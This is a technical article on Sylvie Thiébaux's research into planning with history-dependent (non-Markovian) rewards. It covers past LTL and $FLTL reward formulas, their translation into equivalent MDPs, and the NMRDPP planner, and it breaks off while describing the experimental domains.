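# Sylvie Thiébaux's work on planning with history-dependent rewards and temporal logic goals

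## Rewards that depend on history

Sylvie Thiébaux is a computer scientist who works on automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program decides in advance which actions an agent should take. She is a professor at the Australian National University (ANU) and a research director at the University of Toulouse. According to her ANU page, she received her doctorate at Rennes in 1995. The European Association for Artificial Intelligence (EurAI, 2026) elected her a Fellow for her contributions to planning and decision-making under uncertainty.

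Some of Thiébaux's research addresses a gap in the standard model of planning under uncertainty, which bases rewards on the current state rather than the whole history of events. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2006) presents a temporal logic for specifying history-dependent rewards, a way to turn them into an ordinary planning problem, and a program that compares methods. Papers she co-wrote in 2018 and 2021 replace rewards with bounds on the probability that a temporal formula holds.

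### The standard model and what it leaves out

That model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a finite set of states $S$, with a starting state $s_0$, and a set of actions. For each state $s$ and action $a$ there is a probability $\Pr(s,a,s')$ of landing in each next state $s'$, and for each state there is a reward $R(s)$, a number that the agent collects for being there. The agent always knows which state it is in. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action for each state. Because actions have random outcomes, the same policy can produce many different sequences of states, and its value is an average over them:

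$$V_\pi = \mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[R(\Gamma_0) + \beta\,R(\Gamma_1) + \beta^2 R(\Gamma_2) + \cdots\bigr], \qquad \Gamma_0 = s_0$$

Here $\Gamma_i$ is the state at step $i$, and the discount factor $\beta$, with $0 \le \beta < 1$, makes later rewards count for less. With $\beta = 0.9$, a reward of 1 counts as 1 now, 0.9 at the next step and 0.81 at the step after that. Solving an MDP means finding a policy with the highest value.

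"Markovian" means that the current state alone determines an action's possible outcomes and the agent's reward. The assumption about rewards is awkward because much of what people want from a machine depends on what happens over a stretch of time. Thiébaux and colleagues describe a care robot that is rewarded for making sure that a patient takes a pill exactly once every 8 hours, and penalized if the patient takes it more often. The state of the ward at a single moment does not show whether the robot has succeeded. Similarly, an elevator has to carry passengers efficiently while giving priority to certain customers. It is natural to score the whole trip, because some routes to the same final state are better than others.

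A non-Markovian reward decision process, or NMRDP, changes only the model's reward function, which now takes the entire sequence of states so far, $\Gamma(i) = \langle \Gamma_0, \ldots, \Gamma_i \rangle$. The agent collects $R(\Gamma(i))$ at step $i$. The effects of actions still depend only on the current state. A policy may also use the history, because the right action can depend on what has already happened. *Do It for HER* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error, still uses this definition, with past actions added to the history.

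### One small problem, three rewards

The simplest example in the 2006 paper has two states. In $s_0$ a proposition $p$ is false, and the agent has two actions: $a$ makes $p$ true with probability 0.1, and $b$ makes it true with probability 0.5. If the action fails, the agent stays in $s_0$. In $s_1$, where $p$ is true, the agent can stay or return to $s_0$, and both actions always succeed. The agent receives a reward the first time $p$ is true and never again. The rewarded sequences therefore spend one or more steps in $s_0$ and end with the first arrival in $s_1$. Thiébaux and colleagues call such a set of finite sequences a behaviour, and the agent receives the reward at the end of each sequence in the set.

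The example comes without a size for the reward or a discount factor. Suppose, as an added calculation, that the reward is 1 and $\beta = 0.9$. An agent that always chooses $b$ has, one step later, either collected its 1 with nothing more to come, or it is back where it began. So its value satisfies

$$V = 0.9\,(0.5 \cdot 1 + 0.5\,V),$$

which gives $V = 0.45/0.55 \approx 0.82$. The same sum for an agent that always chooses $a$ gives $0.09/0.19 \approx 0.47$. Choosing $b$ is better, as one would expect. What the agent does after its first $p$ makes no difference at all.

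If the reward is 1 at every step where $p$ holds, staying in $s_1$ forever is worth $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \ldots = 10$ from the moment of arrival. The best policy is therefore to choose $b$ until it reaches $s_1$ and then stay there, which is worth $4.5/0.55 \approx 8.18$ from $s_0$.

Or pay 1 each time $p$ *becomes* true, meaning that it holds now and did not hold one step ago. Sitting in $s_1$ earns nothing after the first step, and the best policy is to go straight back to $s_0$ and try again:

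$$V = 0.9\,\bigl(0.5\,(1 + 0.9\,V) + 0.5\,V\bigr),$$

so $V = 0.45/0.145 \approx 3.10$. The agent undoes $p$ in order to collect the reward for redoing it. If it settled in $s_1$ instead, it would get 0.82.

"Reward the agent for achieving $p$" could mean any of the three. Suppose $p$ is "the room is tidy". Rewarding a robot only the first time $p$ holds gives it no reason to keep the room tidy, while rewarding it at every step where $p$ holds does. Rewarding it each time $p$ becomes true gives it a reason to mess the room up so that it can tidy it again. A designer therefore needs a notation that distinguishes these rewards, and a way to solve the resulting problem.

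### Folding history into the state

Most MDP algorithms require a Markovian reward, so they do not apply directly to an NMRDP. The usual solution is to use expanded states, each combining an original state with the history needed to determine the reward. If only the first $p$ is rewarded, the state needs only one extra bit, which records whether $p$ was true at some earlier step. The two-state example then becomes an MDP with four expanded states: $s_0$ before any $p$, $s_1$ on first arrival (the only one with a reward), and $s_0$ and $s_1$ on later visits. Rewarding each new $p$ takes three expanded states, since $s_1$ splits into "just arrived" and "stayed". Rewarding every step where $p$ is true needs no expansion.

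Thiébaux and colleagues, adapting a definition from earlier work, call an MDP equivalent to an NMRDP if there is a map from its expanded states to the original states such that:

- the starting state maps to the original starting state;
- each expanded state offers the same actions as the original state it maps to;
- wherever the original process can move from $s$ to $t$, each version of $s$ has exactly one successor that is a version of $t$, and every action leads there with its original probability;
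- along any two matching sequences, the reward of the current expanded state equals the reward that the NMRDP gives to the history so far.

The conditions on states and actions match each possible sequence in one process with exactly one in the other, with the same probability, and the condition on rewards ensures that matched sequences have the same reward at every step. So a policy for the expanded MDP has the same value when the agent follows it in the original problem. To follow it, the agent only has to keep track of which expanded state it is in. Remembering more would not help, because an MDP with an infinite horizon always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, as Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2017) recall in *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)*. An optimal policy for the expanded MDP is therefore optimal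 for the NMRDP.

Working out by hand which facts about the history to store in the MDP's states is difficult in general. Each extra true-or-false fact can double the number of states, and most solvers slow down as that number grows. In *Rewarding Behaviors*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996) proposed letting the designer write the reward as temporal logic formulas and having an algorithm construct the equivalent MDP.

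### Past LTL

Their language is past linear temporal logic, past LTL for short, which the 2006 paper abbreviates PLTL. A formula of ordinary propositional logic is true or false of a single state. A past LTL formula is true or false of a finite sequence of states, looked at from its last state. The language adds two operators, $\ominus$ ("previously") and $\mathsf{S}$ ("since"), to "not" and "and":

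- a plain proposition $p$ holds of $\Gamma(i)$ if $p$ is true in the last state, $\Gamma_i$;
- $\neg f$ holds if $f$ does not, and $f_1 \wedge f_2$ holds if both parts do;
- $\ominus f$ holds if there is a previous step ($i > 0$) and $f$ holds of $\Gamma(i-1)$;
- $f_1 \mathbin{\mathsf{S}} f_2$ holds if $f_2$ held at some step $j \le i$ and $f_1$ has held at every step after $j$, up to and including $i$.

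At the first step, $\ominus f$ is false for every $f$, so $\ominus\neg f$ and $\neg\ominus f$ differ there. The abbreviation $\Diamond^{-} f$, "$f$ has been true at some point", stands for the "since" formula $\top \mathbin{\mathsf{S}} f$, where $\top$ is always true. The formula $\ominus^k f$ means "$f$ held $k$ steps ago", and $\Diamond^{-}_k f$ means "$f$ held at one or more of the $k$ steps before this one".

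A reward function is then a list of pairs $(f : r)$, each a formula with a number. At every step the agent receives the sum of the numbers whose formulas hold. Thiébaux and colleagues repeat a number of useful cases from the 1996 paper, among them these:

| Formula | When the reward arrives |
|---|---|
| $f$ | at every step where $f$ holds (an ordinary Markovian reward) |
| $f \wedge \neg\ominus\Diamond^{-} f$ | at the first $f$ only |
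| $\ominus^2 f_1 \wedge \ominus f_2 \wedge f_3$ | when $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ have held at three steps in a row |
| $f \wedge \ominus(\neg f \mathbin{\mathsf{S}} c)$ | at the first $f$ after each command $c$ |
| $f \wedge \Diamond^{-}_k c$ | at every $f$ that comes within $k$ steps after $c$ |

Payment for each new $p$ in the two-state example is $p \wedge \ominus\neg p$. The pill rule fits as well. Let one step be an hour and let $m$ mean that the patient takes the pill. Then $m \wedge \ominus^8 m \wedge \neg\Diamond^{-}_7 m$, with a positive number, pays for a pill exactly eight hours after the last one, and $m \wedge \Diamond^{-}_7 m$, with a negative number, penalises a pill taken too soon. (The first pill of all earns nothing under this pair; a designer who minds can add the formula for a first occurrence.)

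Past LTL can express the star-free sets of sequences and no others, a result that Thiébaux and colleagues take from work of the 1980s. A set of sequences is regular if a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise it. A regular set is star-free if it can be built from single steps with "or", "not" and "followed by", without "repeat any number of times". *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics* (2026) gives the same limit in another form, stating that past LTL on finite sequences is as expressive as first-order logic, which can quantify over single steps but not over sets of steps.

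So no past LTL formula can express a reward for an even number of states that all contain $p$, although one bit, flipped at each step, could track whether the number is even. A designer who built the expanded MDP by hand could include that bit, so the limitation comes from the language, not the MDP. Rewarding equal numbers of steps to the left and to the right would need a counter with no upper limit, which no finite MDP can include.

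Thiébaux and colleagues decline to speculate on how much the limit matters for planning. It mostly seems not to affect their motivating examples, because deadlines and pill intervals count up to a fixed number from an event that the state records. The limit does affect counting in cycles. For example, the language cannot express a reward for a visit at every eighth hour unless the robot's state includes a clock. Brafman and colleagues later adopted a language that covers all regular behaviours.

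### From formula to MDP

Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove devised three translations from past LTL into an equivalent MDP, and all of them rest on one equivalence:

$$f_1 \mathbin{\mathsf{S}} f_2 \;\equiv\; f_2 \vee \bigl(f_1 \wedge \ominus(f_1 \mathbin{\mathsf{S}} f_2)\bigr)$$

"$f_1$ since $f_2$" means that either $f_2$ holds now, or $f_1$ holds now and "$f_1$ since $f_2$" was true one step ago. A program can therefore evaluate this claim about a whole sequence by checking the last state and looking up a stored result for the states before it.

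Regression can split any formula in this way. Given a formula $f$ and a current state $s$, the regression $\mathrm{Reg}(f,s)$ is what must have been true one step earlier for $f$ to be true now. Computing it involves replacing each proposition about the present with its truth value in $s$, removing one "previously" from each part that starts with it, and expanding each "since" with the equivalence. For example, if $f = \ominus\neg q \wedge (p \mathbin{\mathsf{S}} q)$ and $p$ is true and $q$ false in the current state, the regression is $\neg q \wedge (p \mathbin{\mathsf{S}} q)$, which requires that one step earlier $q$ was false and $p$ had held since $q was last true. If $p$ and $q$ are both false now, the regression is "false", so $f$ is false regardless of what happened earlier. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the length of the formula.

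The simplest translation, called PLTLSIM in the 2006 paper, labels each expanded state with every subformula of the reward formulas that is true of the path leading to it, and with the negation of every other subformula. It starts from $s_0$ and works forward. For each possible next state $s'$, it adds a subformula to the new label if the subformula's regression through $s'$ follows from the old label. The label then contains everything needed to compute the current reward, as well as a good deal of information that isn't needed for it.

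An example from the 2006 paper shows the waste. Two propositions, $p$ and $q$, start false, and the reward formula is $q \wedge \ominus\ominus p$, which holds when $q is true now and $p$ was true two steps ago. While $p$ is false, action $a$ gives each proposition an independent 0.8 chance of becoming true. While both are false, action $b$ makes $q$ true with probability 0.8. Neither action has any other effect. If $p$ becomes true while $q$ is still false, the agent reaches a dead end, because neither action can then make $q$ true. The best policy is therefore to take $b$ until $q$ is true, then $a$. PLTLSIM builds eight expanded states from the original four. Three of them are versions of this dead end that differ only in how long ago $p$ became true, which can no longer affect the reward.

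PLTLMIN removes such distinctions by first computing, for each original state, a set of formulas that could still matter there. Every set starts with the reward formulas. The algorithm then regresses the formulas in each state's set through that state, adds the results to the sets of the states that can precede it, and repeats until nothing changes. Only these formulas and their negations may appear in the labels. For the stuck state, the set contains just the reward formula, so the state's three versions collapse into one and the total drops from eight expanded states to six. Bacchus and colleagues intended the result to be the smallest equivalent MDP, but the 2006 experiments revealed problems with this claim. In the worst case, the memory needed to compute the sets and the number of passes over the states grow exponentially with the length of the reward formulas. Some rewards also need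 a large MDP however it is built. To reward $\ominus^k f$, for instance, the state has to carry $k$ bits, one for each of the last $k$ steps.

Both translations produce an explicit list of states for classical solvers such as value iteration and policy iteration, which sweep over the list repeatedly. Every superfluous state slows these solvers down, which is the argument for doing PLTLMIN's extra computation beforehand. PLTLSIM needs less computation, and its output can be shrunk afterwards, but only once the large version has been built.

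The third translation, PLTLSTR, avoids listing the states. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1997), in *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, started from problems that a designer describes with variables and a small decision tree for each action's effect on each variable. A problem with $n$ true-or-false variables has $2^n$ states, and structured solvers avoid enumerating them by working on the trees. PLTLSTR adds a few temporal variables to the description. Each stands for a formula that begins with "previously", so the solver can update it from the values at the step before. The example with $p$ and $q$ needs two, $\ominus p$ and $\ominus\ominus p$. At each step, $\ominus p$ takes the old value of $p$, $\ominus\ominus p$ takes the old value of $\ominus p$, and the reward depends only on the current values of $q$ and $\ominus\ominus p$. The number of new variables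 never exceeds the number of temporal operators in the formulas.

This expansion is crude because every state carries the same extra variables whether it needs them or not. Bacchus and colleagues argue that the solver can compensate by dropping a variable once it finds that no good policy depends on it. In their example, a reward is given for delivering an item within five steps of an order. In bad weather a delivery may be too risky to attempt, and once the solver finds this, it can drop the record of when the order came in. PLTLMIN cannot do the same because it fixes its labels before the search for a policy begins, so it has to keep enough history for every future that any policy, even a very bad one, could reach. Bacchus and colleagues concede that structured solvers are not guaranteed to be efficient, because a policy may have to depend on exactly when $p$ was true during the last $n$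 steps, and its decision tree can then grow exponentially with $n$. They had run no experiments, and left it to later work to find out which kinds of problem favour which method.

By the early 2000s, another family of solvers, including LAO* and LRTDP, could search forward from the starting state and build only the states they needed. These solvers often find an optimal policy after constructing a small part of the MDP, and some return a usable policy if interrupted. Thiébaux and colleagues point out that the existing translations undermine this advantage. PLTLMIN must visit every original state before the solver can start, and the crude translations give the solver too many expanded states to search. The researchers saw no way to fix this within past LTL without unacceptable overhead, so they turned to a logic whose formulas refer to the future.

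## Writing rewards in a forward-looking logic

LAO* and LRTDP are anytime methods that extend a partial policy outwards from $s_0$ until it is optimal or the user stops them. The partial policy can reach "fringe" states for which it has no action yet, and the solver estimates the value of each one. It then generates the successors of one or more fringe states and revises the policy. If the estimates never fall below the true values, the solver eventually finds an optimal policy.

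Such a solver needs a translation that takes an expanded state and an action and immediately produces the next expanded states, without a preparatory pass like PLTLMIN's and without keeping as much irrelevant history as PLTLSIM. A formula about the future makes this easier because it describes what remains to be rewarded. The solver can rewrite the formula after each step and discard the rest.

Thiébaux, Kabanza and Slaney published the first version of such a language in 2002, in *Anytime State-Based Solution Methods for Decision Processes with non-Markovian Rewards*. They called it \$FLTL, which is the abbreviation of future linear temporal logic with a dollar sign in front. The 2006 paper by Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues keeps the language and adds rules for writing safe formulas.

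### The language

The symbol \$ means "the reward is received now". A formula combines \$, "true" ($\top$), "false" ($\bot$), and ordinary propositions and their negations, using "and", "or" and two temporal operators:

- $\bigcirc f$ ("next") means that $f$ holds at the next step;
- $f_1 \mathbin{\mathsf{U}} f_2$ ("until") means that $f_1$ holds from now on until $f_2$ does, if $f_2$ ever holds.

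This "until" is weak, meaning that $f_2$ may never come true, in which case $f_1$ must hold forever. "Always $f$", written $\Box f$, is therefore $f \mathbin{\mathsf{U}} \bot$. A designer can also write $p \to \$$ ("if $p$, then reward"), which stands for $\neg p \vee \$$.

The language has no $\neg\$$, so formulas cannot be used to forbid a reward. Thiébaux and colleagues don't need this negation, because they use formulas only to make sure that rewards are given where they should be. Leaving it out also means that extra rewards can never make a true formula false, so it makes sense to look for the smallest set of rewards that makes a formula true.

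A formula also cannot say that something will happen eventually, with no limit on when. If a designer could write "there will be a reward eventually", withholding the reward at any one step would not make this false, because a later reward could still make it true. A procedure that gives a reward only when the formula requires one at that step would therefore never give any.

### Which sequences a formula rewards

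The truth of \$ depends on the behaviour $B$ that the designer wants to reward. At step $i$, \$ is true if the sequence so far, $\Gamma(i)$, belongs to $B$. Everything else in the language has its usual meaning. Let $\models_B f$ mean that $f$ is true of every sequence of states when the rewards follow $B$. The behaviour that $f$ represents is then

$$B_f = \bigcap\,\{B : \;\models_B f\},$$

the set of finite sequences that belong to every such $B$.

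The formula $\Box(p \to \$)$ means "always, if $p$, then reward". It is true if rewards are given at exactly the steps where $p$ holds, but also if they are given at every step. Intersecting all the reward allocations that make it true leaves only the sequences that end with $p$, since only those must be rewarded. Thiébaux and colleagues call this a "stingy" semantics.

Here are some of their formulas in English:

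| Formula | When the reward arrives |
|---|---|
| $\Box(p \to \$)$ | at every step where $p$ holds |
| $\Box(p \to \Box\$)$ | at every step from the first $p$ onwards |
| $\neg p \mathbin{\mathsf{U}} (p \wedge \$)$ | at the first $p$ only |
| $\Box(c \to \bigcirc(\neg p \mathbin{\mathsf{U}} (p \wedge \$)))$ | at the first $p$ after each command $c$ |
| $\$ \mathbin{\mathsf{U}} \neg p$ | at every step for as long as $p$ has always been true |

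The reward for each *new* $p$ in the two-state example becomes $\Box(\neg p \to \bigcirc(p \to \$))$: whenever $p$ is false, pay at the next step if $p$ is true there. The pill rule also carries over. With $m$ for taking the pill and one step per hour, the formula

$$\Box\bigl(m \to \bigcirc(\neg m \to \bigcirc(\neg m \to \cdots \bigcirc(m \to \$)))\bigr),$$

with seven copies of $\neg m$, rewards a pill exactly eight hours after the last one.

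Whether it is more natural to express a reward in terms of the past or the future depends on the case. Thiébaux and colleagues give the example of letting children have a strawberry dessert because they have been good all day, which rewards past behavior. Promising them a movie if they tidy their room fits the future style better.

### Formulas that go wrong

Some formulas in this language do not describe a sensible reward. For example, $\bigcirc p \to \$$, "if $p$ holds next, reward now", requires a reward before anyone can know whether the agent has earned it. Any first state could be followed by a state with $p$, so every one-state sequence belongs to $B_f$. The agent therefore gets a reward at the first step even if $p$ turns out to be false at the next. Thiébaux and colleagues call such formulas reward-unstable.

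A different problem affects $\Box(p \to \$) \vee \Box(\neg p \to \$)$, "reward every $p$, or reward every not-$p$". Either scheme makes the formula true, but no sequence is rewarded under both, so their intersection is empty. With no rewards, the formula is false of any sequence in which $p$ is sometimes true and sometimes false. Formulas like this, which leave open what to reward, are reward-indeterminate.

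A formula with neither defect is reward-normal. Formally, $f$ is reward-normal if, for every sequence $\Gamma$ and every behaviour $B$,

$$\Gamma \models_B f \quad\text{if and only if}\quad \text{for every } i,\ \Gamma(i) \in B_f \text{ implies } \Gamma(i) \in B.$$

In other words, the formula is true of a sequence exactly when the agent gets all the rewards that $B_f$ requires along that sequence. The formula $\bigcirc p \to \$$ does not meet this condition, because if $p$ is false at the second step, the formula is true without any reward, even though $B_f$ requires one at the first step.

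Reward-normality is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always determine whether a formula has it. Thiébaux and colleagues credit this result to Slaney (2005), in *Semipositive LTL with an uninterpreted past operator*. The algorithm has to build and compare automata, which is intricate in practice, so the 2006 paper also gives four operations that are guaranteed to preserve reward-normality. The designer starts from \$ and builds up, where $m$ is any formula without \$ or temporal operators:

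- **delay:** $\bigcirc f$ starts $f$ one step later;
- **condition:** $m \to f$ starts $f$ only if $m$ holds now;
- **loop:** $f \mathbin{\mathsf{U}} m$ starts a new copy of $f$ at every step until $m$ holds;
- **union:** $f_1 \wedge f_2$ rewards everything that either formula rewards.

The pill formula, for example, is a loop (with $m = \bot$, so that it never ends) around a chain of conditions and delays. Sometimes the designer has to rephrase a formula to follow the rules. They do not allow $\Box((p \wedge \bigcirc q) \to \bigcirc\$)$, which has a "next" inside its condition, but they do allow the equivalent $\Box(p \to \bigcirc(q \to \$))$. The formula for the first $p$ is harder to fit. It is already reward-normal, but building the same behaviour from the four operations takes $(p \to \$) \wedge (\bigcirc(p \to \$) \mathbin{\mathsf{U}} p)$.

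Charles Gretton, a co-author of the 2006 paper, later restricted the language to formulas built with these operations. The 2006 paper had left open whether \$FLTL and past LTL can express the same behaviours. Gretton's *A More Expressive Behavioral Logic for Decision-Theoretic Planning* proves that every behaviour in the restricted language is star-free, so past LTL can express all of them. Neither the restricted language nor past LTL can reward every even-numbered step, for example, because that behaviour is not star-free.

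### Progression

To use these formulas during a search, the solver has to work out the rewards as each new state appears. It does this by progression, which rewrites a formula about the present and future into one about the next step onwards. The rewriting relies on an equivalence that mirrors the one for "since":

$$f_1 \mathbin{\mathsf{U}} f_2 \;\equiv\; f_2 \vee \bigl(f_1 \wedge \bigcirc(f_1 \mathbin{\mathsf{U}} f_2)\bigr)$$

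Let $\mathrm{Prog}(b, s, f)$ be the progression of $f$ through state $s$, where $b$ records whether the agent gets the reward now. To compute it, the solver replaces \$ with the value of $b$ and each ordinary proposition with its truth value in $s$. It replaces $\bigcirc f$ ("next $f$") with $f$, and $f_1 \mathbin{\mathsf{U}} f_2$ with $\mathrm{Prog}(b,s,f_2) \vee (\mathrm{Prog}(b,s,f_1) \wedge (f_1 \mathbin{\mathsf{U}} f_2))$, then simplifies the result. This takes time proportional to the length of the formula.

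The value of $b$ is not given in advance, so at each state the solver first progresses the formula with $b = \text{false}$, meaning no reward. If the result is not $\bot$, the solver withholds the reward and keeps the result as the new formula. If the result is $\bot$, withholding the reward would make the formula false, so the solver grants the reward and progresses the original formula again with $b = \text{true}$.

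Consider the formula for the first $p$, $f = \neg p \mathbin{\mathsf{U}} (p \wedge \$)$. In a state without $p$, progression with no reward gives

$$(\bot \wedge \bot) \vee (\top \wedge f) = f,$$

so the agent gets nothing and the formula stays as it was. In a state with $p$, it gives

$$(\top \wedge \bot) \vee (\bot \wedge f) = \bot,$$

so the solver pays. Progressing again with the reward gives $\top$, which requires nothing further. Here is a run that reaches $p$, leaves and comes back:

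| Step | State | Formula before | Result with no reward | Reward? | Formula after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $s_0$ (no $p$) | $f$ | $f$ | no | $f$ |
| 1 | $s_1$ ($p$) | $f$ | $\bot$ | yes | $\top$ |
| 2 | $s_0$ (no $p$) | $\top$ | $\top$ | no | $\top$ |
| 3 | $s_1$ ($p$) | $\top$ | $\top$ | no | $\top$ |

The formula $\bigcirc p \to \$$, which is short for $\bigcirc\neg p \vee \$$, is unstable. At step 0, progression with no reward gives $\neg p$. That isn't $\bot$, so the solver gives no reward. If $p$ is then true at step 1, $\neg p$ progresses to $\bot$, and giving a reward at step 1 doesn't help because the formula no longer contains \$. The solver should have given the reward at step 0, but the value of $p$ at step 1 wasn't available then.

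One remedy would be to backtrack and change the earlier decision, but Thiébaux and colleagues ruled this out because it would slow the algorithm down. Instead, when a formula becomes $\bot$, the program raises an exception and shows the user the sequence that caused it, and the person who wrote the formula has to fix it.

By their Theorem 1, the method is correct under two conditions. If $f$ is reward-normal and progression along a sequence $\Gamma$ never produces $\bot$, the algorithm gives a reward at step $i$ if and only if $\Gamma(i)$ is in $B_f$. The proof depends on the absence of eventualities, because without them, if the rewards given make a formula false, progression reveals this after finitely many steps. The condition about $\bot$ is necessary even for reward-normal formulas. An odd example is $\bigcirc\bigcirc\top \to \$$, which is logically equivalent to $\$$. The algorithm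 doesn't detect the equivalence, so it withholds the reward and soon reaches $\bot$.

The exception is an incomplete safeguard. The algorithm raises it for $\bigcirc p \to \$$ only if the search reaches a sequence where $p$ holds at the second step, and never raises it for "reward every $p$, or reward every not-$p$". If $p$ holds in the first state, progression with no reward drops the first option and leaves $\Box(\neg p \to \$)$, so the agent then gets a reward for every not-$p$. If $p$ does not hold in the first state, the agent gets a reward for every $p$ instead. Gretton gives a similar example, $\$ \vee \bigcirc\$$ ("reward now or next"), for which the algorithm always gives the reward at the second step. He calls this arguably incorrect and the result for $\bigcirc p \to \$$ "simply wrong".

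None of this can happen in past LTL, where a formula refers only to steps that have already taken place. Thiébaux and colleagues acknowledge this advantage of the older language, but reply that common-sense precautions, such as not making a reward depend on a future event, are enough in routine cases. The four operations offer better protection than the exception, because a designer can check that a formula follows them before running anything. Reward-normality guarantees that a formula describes a definite reward, but that may not be the reward the designer intended. For example, the formula for each new $p$ follows the rules but still rewards the agent for making $p$ false and then true again.

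### Building the MDP during the search

As in past LTL, a full reward function is a set $\phi$ of pairs $(f : r)$, and the rewards add up. For example, the set

$$\{\,\neg p \mathbin{\mathsf{U}} (p \wedge \$) : 5.2,\quad \Box(q \to \Box\$) : 7.3\,\}$$

pays 5.2 at the first $p$ and 7.3 at every step from the first $q$ onwards. If the first $p$ comes at or after the first $q$, the agent gets 12.5 at that step. The rewards are independent, so if a designer wants a bonus for achieving both things, it needs a formula of its own.

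An expanded state is a pair $\langle s, \phi \rangle$ of an original state and the formulas that apply there. The search starts at $\langle s_0, \phi_0 \rangle$, where $\phi_0$ is the designer's reward function. When an action can lead from $s$ to $s'$, the solver progresses every formula in $\phi$ through $s$ and pairs the result with $s'$. The transition has the same probability as in the original problem. In the two-state example with a reward for the first $p$, this produces $\langle s_0, f\rangle$, $\langle s_1, f\rangle$, $\langle s_0, \top\rangle$ and $\langle s_1, \top\rangle$, the same four states that one extra bit of memory gave, but the solver creates each one only when the search reaches it. If the search never explores an action that leaves $s_1$, the solver never creates $\langle s_0, \top\rangle$.

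Two pairs count as the same expanded state if they have the same original state and immediate reward, and their formulas are logically equivalent after progression through that state. Checking this exactly can require both theorem proving and arithmetic, because different sets of formulas can give the same total rewards. For instance, giving 3 for $p$ and 2 for $q$ is the same as giving 5 when both hold, 3 when only $p$ holds and 2 when only $q$ holds. The program uses fast simplification rules instead, so it may keep some duplicates.

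An equivalent MDP of minimal size never has two expanded states that share an original state and lead to the same rewards in every future that the available actions make possible. A solver that builds states as it goes cannot check this, because it lacks information about which futures are possible. Thiébaux and colleagues therefore define a weaker property. An equivalent MDP is *blind minimal* if all its expanded states are reachable and no two that share an original state lead to the same rewards for every sequence of states, including sequences the agent could not produce.

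Their translation always gives a blind minimal MDP if it checks exactly whether formulas are equivalent (Theorem 4). If two versions of a state assigned the same rewards to every continuation, their formulas would be logically equivalent, and the translation would have treated them as a single expanded state. The program uses simplification rules instead of an exact check, so it only approximates this result.

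The dead-end example shows the difference between the two kinds of minimality. In \$FLTL its reward formula is $\Box((p \wedge \bigcirc\bigcirc q) \to \bigcirc\bigcirc\$)$. Although $q$ can never become true in the dead end, progression creates two versions of the dead-end state, one for the agent's arrival and one for later steps, when $q$ would bring an immediate reward if it were true. This gives seven expanded states, compared with six for PLTLMIN and eight for PLTLSIM.

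The gap can be much larger. Suppose the agent earns a reward if $q$ is true exactly $k$ steps after $p$, but no action sequence can make $q$ true then. The smallest MDP does not have to store past values of $p$. Progression still records when $p$ was true over the last $k$ steps, and the number of versions of a state can grow exponentially with $k$. PLTLMIN would avoid this growth, but only after its pass over all the states. Progression handles only the histories that the search explores, so a reward formula that matters only under bad policies may never add any states.

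### Ruling out paths

Designers can instead use formulas without \$ to make the solver ignore certain paths. The idea comes from TLPlan, Fahiem Bacchus and Froduald Kabanza's planner for problems without randomness. TLPlan won the hand-tailored track of the 2002 planning competition. A designer writes a formula $c$ that any promising course of action should satisfy, and the solver progresses it along with the rewards, so each expanded state is a triple $\langle s, \phi, c \rangle$. Once $c$ becomes $\bot$, no action is available and the search abandons that path. For example, the formula $\Box(p \to \bigcirc q)$ eliminates every path on which $p$ is not followed immediately by $q$.

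This can greatly reduce the number of states the solver has to build, and so improve the policy it finds before a deadline. The method is limited when actions have random outcomes, because a formula of this kind describes a single path, while good advice about an action often depends on all its possible results and how likely they are. Thiébaux and colleagues suggest that logics with branching futures or probabilities would suit the task better.

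They also note that the same formulas can express history-dependent constraints on how the system behaves. Such a constraint can change which policy is best, as well as how quickly the solver finds it. In the two-state example with a reward for each new $p$, the best policy keeps leaving $s_1$ and returning, and is worth about 3.10. Adding $\Box(p \to \bigcirc p)$, which requires $p to keep holding once it holds, rules out every path on which the agent leaves $s_1$. The best remaining policy is to reach $s_1$ and stay there, worth about 0.82. The formula corrects the reward if the designer wanted $p$ to stay true, as with a tidy room, but it excludes the intended policy if the designer wanted $p$ achieved repeatedly.

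## The NMRDPP planner, its experiments and its successors

Before 2003 nobody had published an implementation of these translations, so it was unclear whether PLTLMIN's preparatory pass was worth the extra computation, or how much worse a solver performed with a blind-minimal MDP than with a truly minimal one. In *Implementation and Comparison of Solution Methods for Decision Processes with Non-Markovian Rewards*, Gretton, Price and Thiébaux (2003) introduced NMRDPP (Non-Markovian Reward Decision Process Planner), a program that runs all the methods through one interface.

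### The planner

The user describes the actions, the starting state and the rewards. Each reward is a formula in past LTL or \$FLTL with a name and a number, and the user can add control formulas in the same language. In the example that Thiébaux and colleagues give, a coin starts on tails. Flipping it gives heads or tails with equal probability, and tilting it turns it over with probability 0.1. The agent earns 5.0 for the first head and 1.0 each time it completes the sequence heads, heads, tails:

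$$\text{heads} \wedge \neg\ominus\Diamond^{-}\text{heads} : 5.0 \qquad\quad \ominus^2\text{heads} \wedge \ominus\text{heads} \wedge \neg\text{heads} : 1.0$$

With a discount factor of 0.9 (an added assumption), the best policy is to flip on tails, tilt after a single head so that the coin probably stays on heads, and flip after two heads in a row. The coin shows heads in the last two cases, so the agent needs the history to choose correctly.

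NMRDPP works in three phases: preprocessing, expansion and solving. Preprocessing does any work a translation needs beforehand, such as PLTLMIN's pass over the states, and \$FLTL needs none. Expansion builds the whole equivalent MDP before it is solved, which value iteration and policy iteration require, but the user would skip this phase with a search method such as LAO\*. The program can solve the MDP with value iteration, policy iteration, LAO\* or SPUDD, a structured solver that uses decision diagrams (decision trees with their repeated parts merged).

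Thiébaux and colleagues also tried a variant, PLTLSTR(A), which first computes the expanded states reachable from the start and then runs the solver only on those.

### Comparing the methods

The main experiments used four hand-made domains, each with $n$ propositions that all start false:

- In SPUDD-LINEAR, action $a_i$ makes $p_i$ true and all earlier propositions false. This is a best case for SPUDD.
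- In SPUDD-EXPON, $a_i$ makes $p_i$ true only if all earlier propositions are true, and then makes those false, much like counting in binary. This is a worst case for SPUDD.
- In ON/OFF, each proposition has its own "turn on" and "turn off" actions, which sometimes fail.
- In COMPLETE, any action can lead to any of the $2^n$ states.

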